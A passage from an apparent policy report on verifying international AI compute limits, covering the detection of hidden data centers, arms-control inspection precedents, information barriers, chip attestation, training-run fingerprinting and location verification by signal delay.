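Even with accurate records, a search can miss hidden computing. In 2021 Chinese authorities shut down cryptocurrency mines, and the state power company in Sichuan province flagged 26 projects for closure. Data from Cambridge University showed almost no Bitcoin mining in China that August, but put the country's share of the world total at 22.3% in September. Cambridge took this to mean that substantial mining had gone underground. The Chinese government controlled the grid and wanted to find the miners, but it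 still missed a great deal of computing. A foreign government looking for undeclared data centers would have less information, and the state hiding them would have more resources than a Bitcoin miner.

A foreign government could try to steal grid data, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Comparing a country's total electricity generation with its total consumption would be much too crude to reveal a 32 MW site, which uses about 0.28 TWh a year. In Britain, the uncertainty in annual distribution losses is at least 0.15% of the electricity distributed. China generates around 10,000 TWh a year, so the same uncertainty there would be about 15 TWh, enough to conceal more than 50 such sites.

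The 26 kW and 32 MW figures would be much the same in any country, since they depend on the chips and their cooling. The inspection counts would vary because they depend on US buildings and industry, and on meter data that cut the list of candidates from millions to 235,000. If inspectors had no meter data and had to treat all 5.9 million US commercial buildings as candidates, finding one of 131 sites would take about 67,000 inspections a year instead of 2,649. China has far more heavy industry than the United States, so it probably has more places where a large load would look normal.

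Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a data center of any size can stay out of electricity records by generating its own power off the grid. However, the generators may be visible from above. In spring 2025, an aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, when the company had been offered permits for only 15. Local residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. A government that uses off-grid power to avoid electricity records may therefore make a data center easier to spot by satellite, unless the site already had a power plant.

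### Intercepted communications

Signals intelligence needs no cooperation and has no obvious lower limit on the size of data center it can detect, but most of a training run's traffic stays inside the building because the chips exchange updates over an internal network. An outside eavesdropper would see at most an occasional transfer of data or software, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a careful operator can eliminate even that.

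Cryptocurrency miners are easier to find through network traffic because they have to stay in contact with outside services. Officials in Jiangsu, China, identified 4,502 internet addresses used for mining by watching for traffic to those services. An AI training run spread over many sites would also have to send updates between them, but a state could encrypt the updates and carry them on its own cables.

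Intelligence agencies probably have a better chance of intercepting communications among the people building an undeclared data center, who have to order cooling equipment, arrange deliveries and report delays to their superiors. The agencies keep secret how much of this they can collect, and they may be unable to prove what they learn to other governments without revealing how they learned it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence as one of six main ways to verify an agreement, but describes its effectiveness as unclear and its findings as hard for third parties to check.

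### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues also include whistleblowers and staff interviews among their six main methods, and treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten rely more on satellites for large sites. The difference matters most for small or well-disguised sites, which show little in satellite images but still need staff.

Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. For 20,000 chips, that comes to more than three a day, so the site would need permanent technicians as well as guards, electricians and the people who built it. Suppose 200 people know about the site, and each has a 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. Over two years, the chance that at least one does so is

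$$1 - 0.99^{400} \approx 98\%$$

If each person's chance is only 0.1%, the result falls to 33%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why Baker and colleagues say whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Armed forces are good at keeping that number small and selecting for loyalty.

Rewards might encourage insiders to report undeclared data centers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties, and three informants in a case against Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But an engineer at a secret Chinese or American military site would face a long prison sentence or worse, and the host government wouldn't help them claim a reward. A foreign government can recruit sources without permission, but it would need the host's consent to hold the regular, private interviews that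 Wasil and colleagues suggest.

Informants can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. A tip about a secret data center would be much more convincing if satellite images showed new cooling equipment at the same address.

### What changes on a military base

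Many of the clues that expose a commercial data center are missing on a military base. A company has to apply for permits, reassure investors and deal with neighbors, and Epoch AI learns a great deal from the resulting documents. A base may publish nothing. Fences, backup generators and windowless buildings are normal there, so they don't suggest a data center. If the base buys its power in bulk and distributes it internally, the power company's meter won't show which building uses it.

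However, putting a data center on a military base doesn't necessarily hide it. The NSA's data center in Utah is on Camp Williams, a National Guard base, and needs about 65 MW. Its existence and approximate size are known, though its use is secret. By Parshall's one-fifth rule, a base would have to use an average of 160 MW before a 32 MW training site could be hidden in its electricity use, and probably very few bases use that much. A 2,048-chip site would need a base that averages only about 16 MW. Spreading a 10^27 FLOP run over a dozen bases might therefore be harder to detect than building one large site, though more people would know about it with each additional base.

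Foreign intelligence agencies have also photographed other countries' military bases for decades, so they can compare new images with old ones. A row of chillers that appeared last spring is much more informative than one that has always been there. But even a good image would show only that the base has a data center and its approximate size. The government could say the data center was for logistics or weather forecasting, or point to a military exemption if the agreement had one. And if inspectors could never enter bases, random inspections elsewhere would not find chips kept on a base, however many inspections there were.

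### The SALT rule against interference

The United States and the Soviet Union had to deal with hidden military activity before either would accept inspectors. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, which ruled out blinding a satellite with a laser. Each also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded such verification, so neither could cover a new missile silo to hide it.

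The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current construction practices. This exception led to arguments about ordinary-looking covers. Moscow complained about the shelters American crews put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. Washington said the shelters were protection from the weather, but made them smaller in 1977.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement include a similar promise of non-interference. This promise would protect the satellites, but the SALT wording would do little to expose data centers, because putting computers indoors is an ordinary construction practice. Negotiators would have to be more specific, for example by requiring any building that draws more than a certain amount of power to keep its cooling equipment and substation visible from above, and by treating failure to do so as a violation in itself. Other governments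 could then object to a hidden cooling system without first proving what it cooled.

Armed forces would probably resist such a rule for underground command posts, which they build to survive an attack. A rule on communications would meet even more resistance. The unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encrypting radio signals from missile tests when this would impede verification, but no intelligence agency is likely to stop encrypting its computer networks.

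Later US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties repeated the promise of non-interference, most recently New START, which expired in February 2026. China never joined any of them, so a US-China AI agreement would have to establish the rule between the two countries for the first time.

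## Inspecting secret sites without exposing their secrets

Satellites can show that a military base has a large data center, but inspectors have to go inside to count the chips. Armed forces have let rivals' inspectors into missile bases and weapons factories before, so secrecy alone doesn't rule out inspections. But inspectors also learn things unrelated to the agreement.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

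Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse unrestricted inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a government could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

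In their model, inspections have to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If τ is the chance that inspectors notice cheating in a given period, an agreement is possible only when

$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}$$

The lower limit comes from the cheater's calculation. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within the period, *G* the gain from success compared with getting caught, *k* the cost of trying, and *S* what the state loses if the agreement collapses. If future losses count as much as present ones, Coe and Vaynman's condition works out to

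$$\tau_{\min} = \frac{(\lambda G - k)/S - \lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

Suppose a secret effort costs a government 0.2 and has a 10% chance of gaining it 10, while losing the agreement would set it back by 2. Inspectors then need a 33% chance of noticing the effort to deter it. If the gain doubles to 20, they need an 89% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show how much more access inspectors need when a government expects a technology to be decisive.

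The upper limit depends on what other secrets are at the site. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit, and the two sides in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. But the model assumes that both would rather avoid a race. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) doubts that this is true of a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about nuclear talks and finds neither side seriously open to a deal today.

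The secret a government wants to protect may be a weakness. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it didn't want France to find out. The chip shortage at the American spy agencies, which leaked in 2026, was a similar secret.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s to protect himself. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. A government that keeps inspectors out of a data center may likewise be hiding something other than a training run.

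### How data centers compare with other technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They sort 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely each technology is used in the armed forces and the economy.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: treaties with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
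| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, space technology since 1970: almost no treaties |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Inspectors there need close access to tell the two versions apart, but that access also exposes much else. The only treaty they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system. They expect military AI to end up there too, because only a system's inner workings would show what it is for, and governments won't reveal those.

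This conclusion applies less well to a limit on training. Vaynman and Volpe wrote about military uses of AI, and they left components such as microprocessors out of their data. If a limit covers every large training run, inspectors don't have to tell military models from civilian ones. They still have to tell training from inference, but, as with Venado, a low enough chip count can rule out a forbidden run without anyone seeing the software.

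Inspectors would also learn things they didn't come to verify, which makes the trade-off between verification and secrecy more severe. Daley warns that someone monitoring a large cluster could find out how fast a country can mobilize computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. He ranks AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in how severe this trade-off is.

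A technology can also move out of the dead zone or away from it. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, partly because the United States wanted to inspect both Soviet missiles and Soviet space rockets. The two used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos while larger space rockets still used well-known launch pads, and American negotiators dropped the demand. Governments could also make AI easier to inspect by training models in a few large, known buildings and keeping intelligence work elsewhere.

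### Counting warheads under covers

The United States and Russia counted each other's warheads for years without seeing them. Under New START, an inspection of a missile base went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors arrived in the country and named a base, and the host stopped moving missiles there.
2. At the base, the host told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
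4. The host's crew opened its front section out of sight and put a separate cover over each warhead.
5. The inspectors counted the covered objects.
6. If the host said that one of the objects wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

The count gave some assurance that the whole list was accurate, because the host didn't know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose. But in 2005 the US State Department complained that some covers Russia used under the earlier START treaty made the warheads hard to count.

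Inspectors didn't need to prove that a covered object was a real warhead, because the treaty set a maximum and Russia gained nothing by passing off an empty shell as a warhead. A limit on chips would work the same way. Inspectors would need to know that a site had no more chips than it had declared, but not whether all of them worked.

Factories were harder to inspect. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for thirteen years to make sure that no banned SS-20 missiles left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk also made permitted missiles, so the Americans used a sensor that could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing its design. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do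 is the real problem* reports that inspectors at missile bases could measure neutrons to tell the SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage.

Soviet leaders had long refused such visits. Coe and Vaynman report that the leaders changed their minds partly because they concluded that the armed forces were hiding their own incompetence more than they were protecting the country's strength. The severity of the trade-off is therefore partly a matter of judgment, and the agency that would host the inspectors may not be the best judge.

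Neither the United States nor Russia now has a right to inspect the other's nuclear forces. Both stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no agreed replacement. The 2020 counts remained somewhat useful for a while because missiles take years to build, but a count of AI chips would go out of date within months.

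### Challenge inspections

New START inspectors could visit only bases on an agreed list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours.

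The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then dispute the site's boundaries and take up to 108 hours before letting them in, so five days can pass between the notice and the inspection. Starting 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, the host has to record every vehicle that leaves the site. Once the inspectors reach the site, they can check the traffic themselves.

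Inside, the host can use managed access, which lets it hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance. It can also have inspectors pick a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question some other way.

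These rules would need changes for a data center. Logging off the computers barely hinders an inspection of a chemical plant, but at a data center the inspector is there to examine them. The delay is also too long. A site with 20,000 H100s has 2,500 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or 325 tons, and a well-prepared host might remove most of them in a day or two. The host couldn't remove the power lines and cooling plant as quickly, and would have to explain why an empty hall had 32 MW of electricity and cooling.

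No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Western governments accused Syria of using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, but they relied on special fact-finding missions instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a suspected violator has a powerful ally. An accuser might also have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect could claim to be innocent. The right to request an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

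Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest letting unusual computing data trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help politically only if false alarms were rare, because armed forces wouldn't accept foreign inspectors every time a faulty meter gave a strange reading.

### Nuclear inspectors at military sites

The IAEA mainly checks declared civilian plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, finds that its safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, especially before the 1990s, although every such program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The agency can ask to visit other places, including military ones, but it can't force its way in.

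In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear program, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request did not get inspectors into the sites, but the refusal gave other governments a warning.

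Iran let the agency visit buildings at its Parchin military base twice in 2005, and the inspectors found nothing unusual. In 2012 they asked to see a different building there. Iran refused, and satellite images then showed demolition and earthmoving around it. When Iran agreed in 2015, its own technicians took the samples while the agency watched. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything. The agency said the demolition and earthmoving had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

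Inspectors would lose even more evidence from a three-year delay at a data center, because an operator can erase the records of a training run in minutes, while uranium dust can survive a renovation.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors closely monitor uranium and centrifuge plants. Inspectors could also ask to see suspicious sites elsewhere, and resolving a dispute about access could take up to 24 days. But Coe and Vaynman point out that the deal included no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They think Iran would have rejected a more intrusive deal because the United States could have used what inspectors saw to choose targets.

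### Devices that answer yes or no

Inspectors sometimes need a measurement that would reveal a secret. The radiation from a nuclear warhead can prove that it contains plutonium, but a detailed reading also gives away parts of the design. Engineers developed information barriers, which take the full measurement inside a sealed box and show only a green or red light. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on an information barrier to check whether a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

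The host needs to know that the box doesn't store or transmit the secret reading, and the inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged it to always show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector randomly choose which to use and which to take apart. The host then keeps the box that measured the warhead.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different method in 2014, in which the secret never enters the equipment. The inspector sends neutrons through a warhead and counts how many reach each detector behind it. The host secretly preloads each detector with counts, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If 300 neutrons should reach a particular detector, the host preloads it with 700 counts. A genuine warhead then produces a reading of 1,000 on every detector, so the inspector learns nothing about the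 design. A fake that lets 400 neutrons reach that detector produces a reading of 1,100.

The host could preload 600 counts to disguise the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one taken from a missile that the inspector chose. The inspector then decides at random which detectors go behind which object. Half the time, the detector with 600 counts ends up behind the genuine warhead and shows 900. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%. In a 2016 laboratory experiment, the method distinguished between different arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes. No treaty has used this method or relied on an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

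An information barrier could be simpler for a data center. A sealed meter on the power line could show a green light if the site's average load stayed below an agreed maximum, without revealing the load itself. A government could then prove that it had fewer than 20,000 chips without revealing whether it had 5,000 or 15,000, as long as inspectors knew how much computing the latest chips got from each megawatt.

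A similar idea applies to data leaving the building. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a device that sees all outgoing traffic but sends its owner only short codes calculated from it. The host checks every code before it leaves, so it can be sure the device isn't smuggling out anything else. Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to check what a monitor collects and keeps, instead of having to trust inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see. He regards filterability as unproven against a rival state, which could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and reanalyze them years later with better AI.

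### The biological program that inspectors couldn't prove

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments learned the program's size in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

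In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw fermenters and test chambers that looked far too large for vaccine research, but no weapons, and their hosts denied working on any. Ken Alibek, a senior program manager who escorted them, later wrote that when they reached a chamber for testing explosives, the hosts said the light bulb had burned out.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit their non-military biological sites at any time, conduct interviews and take samples. Visits to military sites were to follow. British and American teams went to several civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams went to Pfizer plants in the United States. The Pfizer visits helped turn American drug companies against inspections. The three governments never agreed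 on terms for the military visits, and the process collapsed in the mid-1990s. Foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories.

The plan to open civilian sites first and military ones later left out the places that mattered most. Other governments should be wary of an AI agreement that postpones inspections of military data centers in the same way, since the side that benefits from the delay has little reason to end it.

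The biological case was harder than a compute limit would be in one important respect. The convention bans biological agents according to their purpose and sets no maximum size for a fermenter, so the Soviet hosts could always claim to be making vaccines. A limit on the number of chips would apply whatever they were used for. If inspectors found 60,000 chips in a building declared to have 20,000, the host would be in violation even if it used them only for weather forecasting.

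### Inside a classified data center

Suppose foreign inspectors want to check a military site with a declared 20,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, because this requires access but no new technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues add that a person walking past racks of AI chips learns little that is sensitive, unlike a person walking through an advanced weapons factory. The host would still want to conceal a good deal.

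| What inspectors check | What the host hides | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, with a random sample opened | Screens, labels, cabling, stored data | Number and type of chips |
| Average load on the power feeds | Second-by-second changes | How much hardware the site can run |
| Flow and temperature of the cooling water | The computing halls | Whether the power reading is complete |
| Cables leaving the building | The data they carry | Whether the site could share a training run with others |

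The inspectors would begin by counting all the racks, which the host could cover as it would cover warheads, and choosing some to open. With four eight-chip servers in each rack, 20,000 chips fill 625 racks. If the host had put more powerful chips in a tenth of the racks, opening 28 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those racks.

Inspectors can use a site's power draw to check their chip count, but not to replace it. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s draw about 20 MW before cooling, but newer chips do far more calculation with the same power. Inspectors who saw only the power meter could therefore be badly wrong about what the site could train.

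The cooling water gives a separate measurement of the power. It carries away the chips' heat at a rate of

$$\text{heat} = \text{flow} \times 4.2\ \text{kJ per kg per °C} \times \text{temperature rise}$$

Cooling water that warms by 10°C must flow at about 480 liters a second to remove 20 MW of heat. Inspectors can measure the flow and the temperature rise from outside the pipe, without entering the computing halls. If the power meter shows 20 MW but the water carries away 30 MW, the site has an undeclared electricity supply.

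Evidence can also be hard to separate from secrets in measurements of a site's power supply. A meter that takes frequent readings might detect the regular power swings of a training run, but it could also reveal when an intelligence agency was busiest. The host would probably allow only daily averages, which inspectors could still use to calculate an upper limit on how many chips the site was running.

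Cables are less informative. A building with no outside connection would have great difficulty sharing a training run with other sites, but someone could still carry a finished model out on a pocket-sized drive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes.

The host would worry most about what inspectors might leave behind. Intelligence agencies ban phones from such buildings and would search the halls for hidden microphones after every visit. They might also want to shut down the computers and remove the drives before each visit. At $2 per chip-hour, a day's shutdown would cost about $960,000, a small fraction of the site's price. An agency that needed its models every day could shut down one hall at a time, as long as inspectors sealed each hall afterward so that nobody could move chips between halls.

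If everything matched, the inspectors could conclude that the site had no more than 20,000 H100s, which would need at least two years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Annual inspections could therefore show that the site wasn't growing into one that could break the limit quickly, without anyone reading its software. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips could finish a forbidden run in less than five months, so counting them would not be enough.

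Counting makes it easier to find staff, because an electrician and a cooling engineer could do most of the inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The number of visits would probably depend more on politics than on calculations like these. Daley recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from seismology. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

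### Data centers on military bases

Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from advanced weapons and weapons plants. Inspectors who have to cross a bomber base to reach a data center may learn more on the way than they do inside, so the host might refuse them entry or have to move thousands of chips to a site that is easier to inspect.

American plans do the opposite. The AI Arsenal would put chips in hardened, highly secure data centers. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies land for AI data centers on five of its bases, including Edwards in California, where it tests new aircraft. Earlier that year, the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers. Two of them, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, also do nuclear weapons work.

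These places have land, guards and often a good power supply, and recent events have strengthened the case for protection. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media claimed that Iran attacked the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Commanders aware of that attack would be reluctant to put military chips in an ordinary building and tell a rival where it was.

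Harack and colleagues suggest a way to keep the chips' location secret even from inspectors. Both sides would check the chips at a shared facility and seal them in a shipping container, which the host could then take anywhere. Sensors inside would report any tampering. But the inspecting side might find a container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing its sensors' reaction. Broken chips would also stay broken until the container went back for inspection. At about 100 H100s per container, 40,000 chips would need 400 containers. They call the idea highly speculative, and it would suit a few small military systems better than a large data center.

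Secrecy about location matters less for large sites, which rival satellites will probably find anyway. The host could keep such a data center on a base for protection and still make inspections tolerable by giving it its own fenced compound, with a gate on the outer edge of the base and separate power and cooling lines. Inspectors could drive in without passing the aircraft and read the meters without entering the halls. Like the missile plant in Utah, the base would still have to accept foreign visitors, who would be within sight of its runways. Congress hadn't funded the AI Arsenal by late November 2026, so the Pentagon could still add the extra gate to its plans before construction starts.

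## Having the chip report on itself

An inspector who has counted the chips at a secret site, or checked random servers at a military depot, still doesn't know what the chips have computed. The chips could supply some of that information. Modern AI chips can already sign statements about their identity and software, and with further development they might keep records of the models they helped to train.

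### A signed report, step by step

Attestation works in much the same way for AI chips as for other secure hardware:

1. The chip contains a secret key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. A small protected part of the chip measures the firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The measurement is a hash, so changing a single line of the firmware changes the result.
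3. The verifier sends a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip adds its measurements to the challenge and signs both with the secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and traces the certificate back to the manufacturer.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the manufacturer's values for approved firmware.

Because the challenge is new each time, the host can't replay a valid reply it recorded earlier. Other computers can't answer in the chip's place because they don't have the key. The final comparison reveals altered firmware.

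Nvidia includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data center chips. Software on each server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of H100s can still use Fleet Intelligence for other purposes, such as spotting faults.

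A pass means that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware answered the challenge. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes result fields that include whether the random number matched, whether the measurements matched, and which driver and firmware versions the chip was running. No field counts calculations or identifies a model, so a chip that had just spent 90 days on a forbidden training run would pass, as would one that had sat idle.

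Fleet Intelligence also records how busy the chips are and how much power they use, which would reveal more about the amount of computing. But these readings come from software on the host's server, so a state could probably alter them before sending them. Even unaltered readings wouldn't distinguish training from heavy inference.

### Fingerprints of a training run

The idea of having chips log their training comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, change at every step of training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip's memory holds the current weights for one piece of the model.

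Shavit's firmware would pause a chip at random moments, copy its share of the model's weights and compute a hash of the copy. The operator would keep the copy and the chip would keep the hash, so the operator couldn't later present a different copy undetected. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before a pause.

Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a record of the training that led to those weights, including the data, the settings and saved versions of the model. From a genuine record, inspectors could work out how much computing the run had used. The operator would first hand over only hashes of the record, then reveal its contents inside a small, isolated computer cluster that both sides trusted. Inspectors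 would repeat short stretches of the training there to check that the record was genuine.

That test is the weakest part of the scheme. Two runs of the same training steps diverge because of hardware noise, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Other researchers have built false records that passed an earlier version of the test. Shavit expects the problem to be harder for an arms control inspector, because a state might be willing to spend more on a false record than it spent on the training. Shavit leaves a reliable test to future work.

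More than three years later, no chipmaker is known to sell a chip that logs weights. Baker and colleagues find that some of the necessary security features are already common because they also protect customers from hackers. One is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware. But nobody has worked out how to establish which code ran, and where in memory the model was, when the operator may be trying to disguise both.

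AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish AI training from other jobs. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to stay exempt from monitoring, and an army would presumably exempt its classified chips first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner let inspectors monitor.

### How many chips to sample

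If a training run used a fraction *f* of a state's chips, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that at least one of them took part is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Inspectors need 14 checks to have about a 95% chance of finding a run that used 20% of the chips, and about 300 checks if it used 1%. The total number of chips hardly matters. In a state with a million H100s, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would use about a third of them, so eight checks would be enough.

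A check can detect a chip that took part only if the chip logged a fingerprint. Shavit assumes that a chip logs one every ten days on average, which gives a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of at least one in 30 days. This raises the number of checks needed from 300 to about 314.

A state can hide from satellites and budget analysts by using fewer chips for longer, but this barely helps against sampling. If the state halves the number of chips and doubles the length of the run, inspectors have twice as long to find one of the chips. Shavit calculates that stretching a run improves the chance of evasion by less than 5%.

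The table applies Shavit's full formula to a state with a million H100s and to a world with 50 million, roughly the stock at the end of 2026. It assumes that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, and that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. Fingerprints from early in a run can't prove a violation, so any run that passed half the limit would require an explanation.

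| Limit on a training run | Checks a year, one state | Checks a year, world | Inspectors, world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 150 | 7,600 | 8 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,500 | 76,000 | 76 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15,000 | 760,000 | 760 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 150,000 | 7.6 million | 7,600 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit. Inspections for a limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be easy to staff, while the 10^24 limit in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed would need an agency many times larger. The number of checks also rises with the world's computing capacity, so it would more than double every year at the current growth rate.

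These numbers depend on inspectors drawing from a complete list of chips, including the classified ones. They also depend on treating the whole country's chips as one pool, because a government could order several companies to contribute a few chips each to a shared run.

### Where a chip is

A verifier can limit how far away a chip might be by timing its reply. Signals travel through ordinary optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and the reply has to make the trip in both directions:

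$$\text{distance} \le \frac{200\ \text{km/ms} \times \text{round trip in ms}}{2}$$

If a signed reply comes back over fiber after 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, since cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. The host can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can do little to make it look nearer. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fiber, so a cautious verifier would use 1,500 km. Replies to servers in several cities narrow the area further.

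*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says this method is much harder to fake than GPS and that a software-only version would probably be fairly cheap. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends combining such a system with physical inspections to follow up leads, and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

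One limit of locating a chip by its response delay is precision. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai but not to tell neighboring data centers apart, and the method doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely. The delay also locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so if someone managed to copy the key to another device, that device could answer from a permitted address while the chip worked somewhere else.

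In early December 2026, US law did not yet require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some means of detecting diverted chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 the act got the last approval it needed to join the annual defense bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a committee's version from March. That version gives the department a year to act and lets it choose among several methods, including on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

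The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff at Nvidia, an association member, privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia has since taken some steps that no law required. It first announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence as optional. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool estimates location from signal delay and data about the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging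 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers just over 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with missing processors, had imported at least 136,000 on its own.

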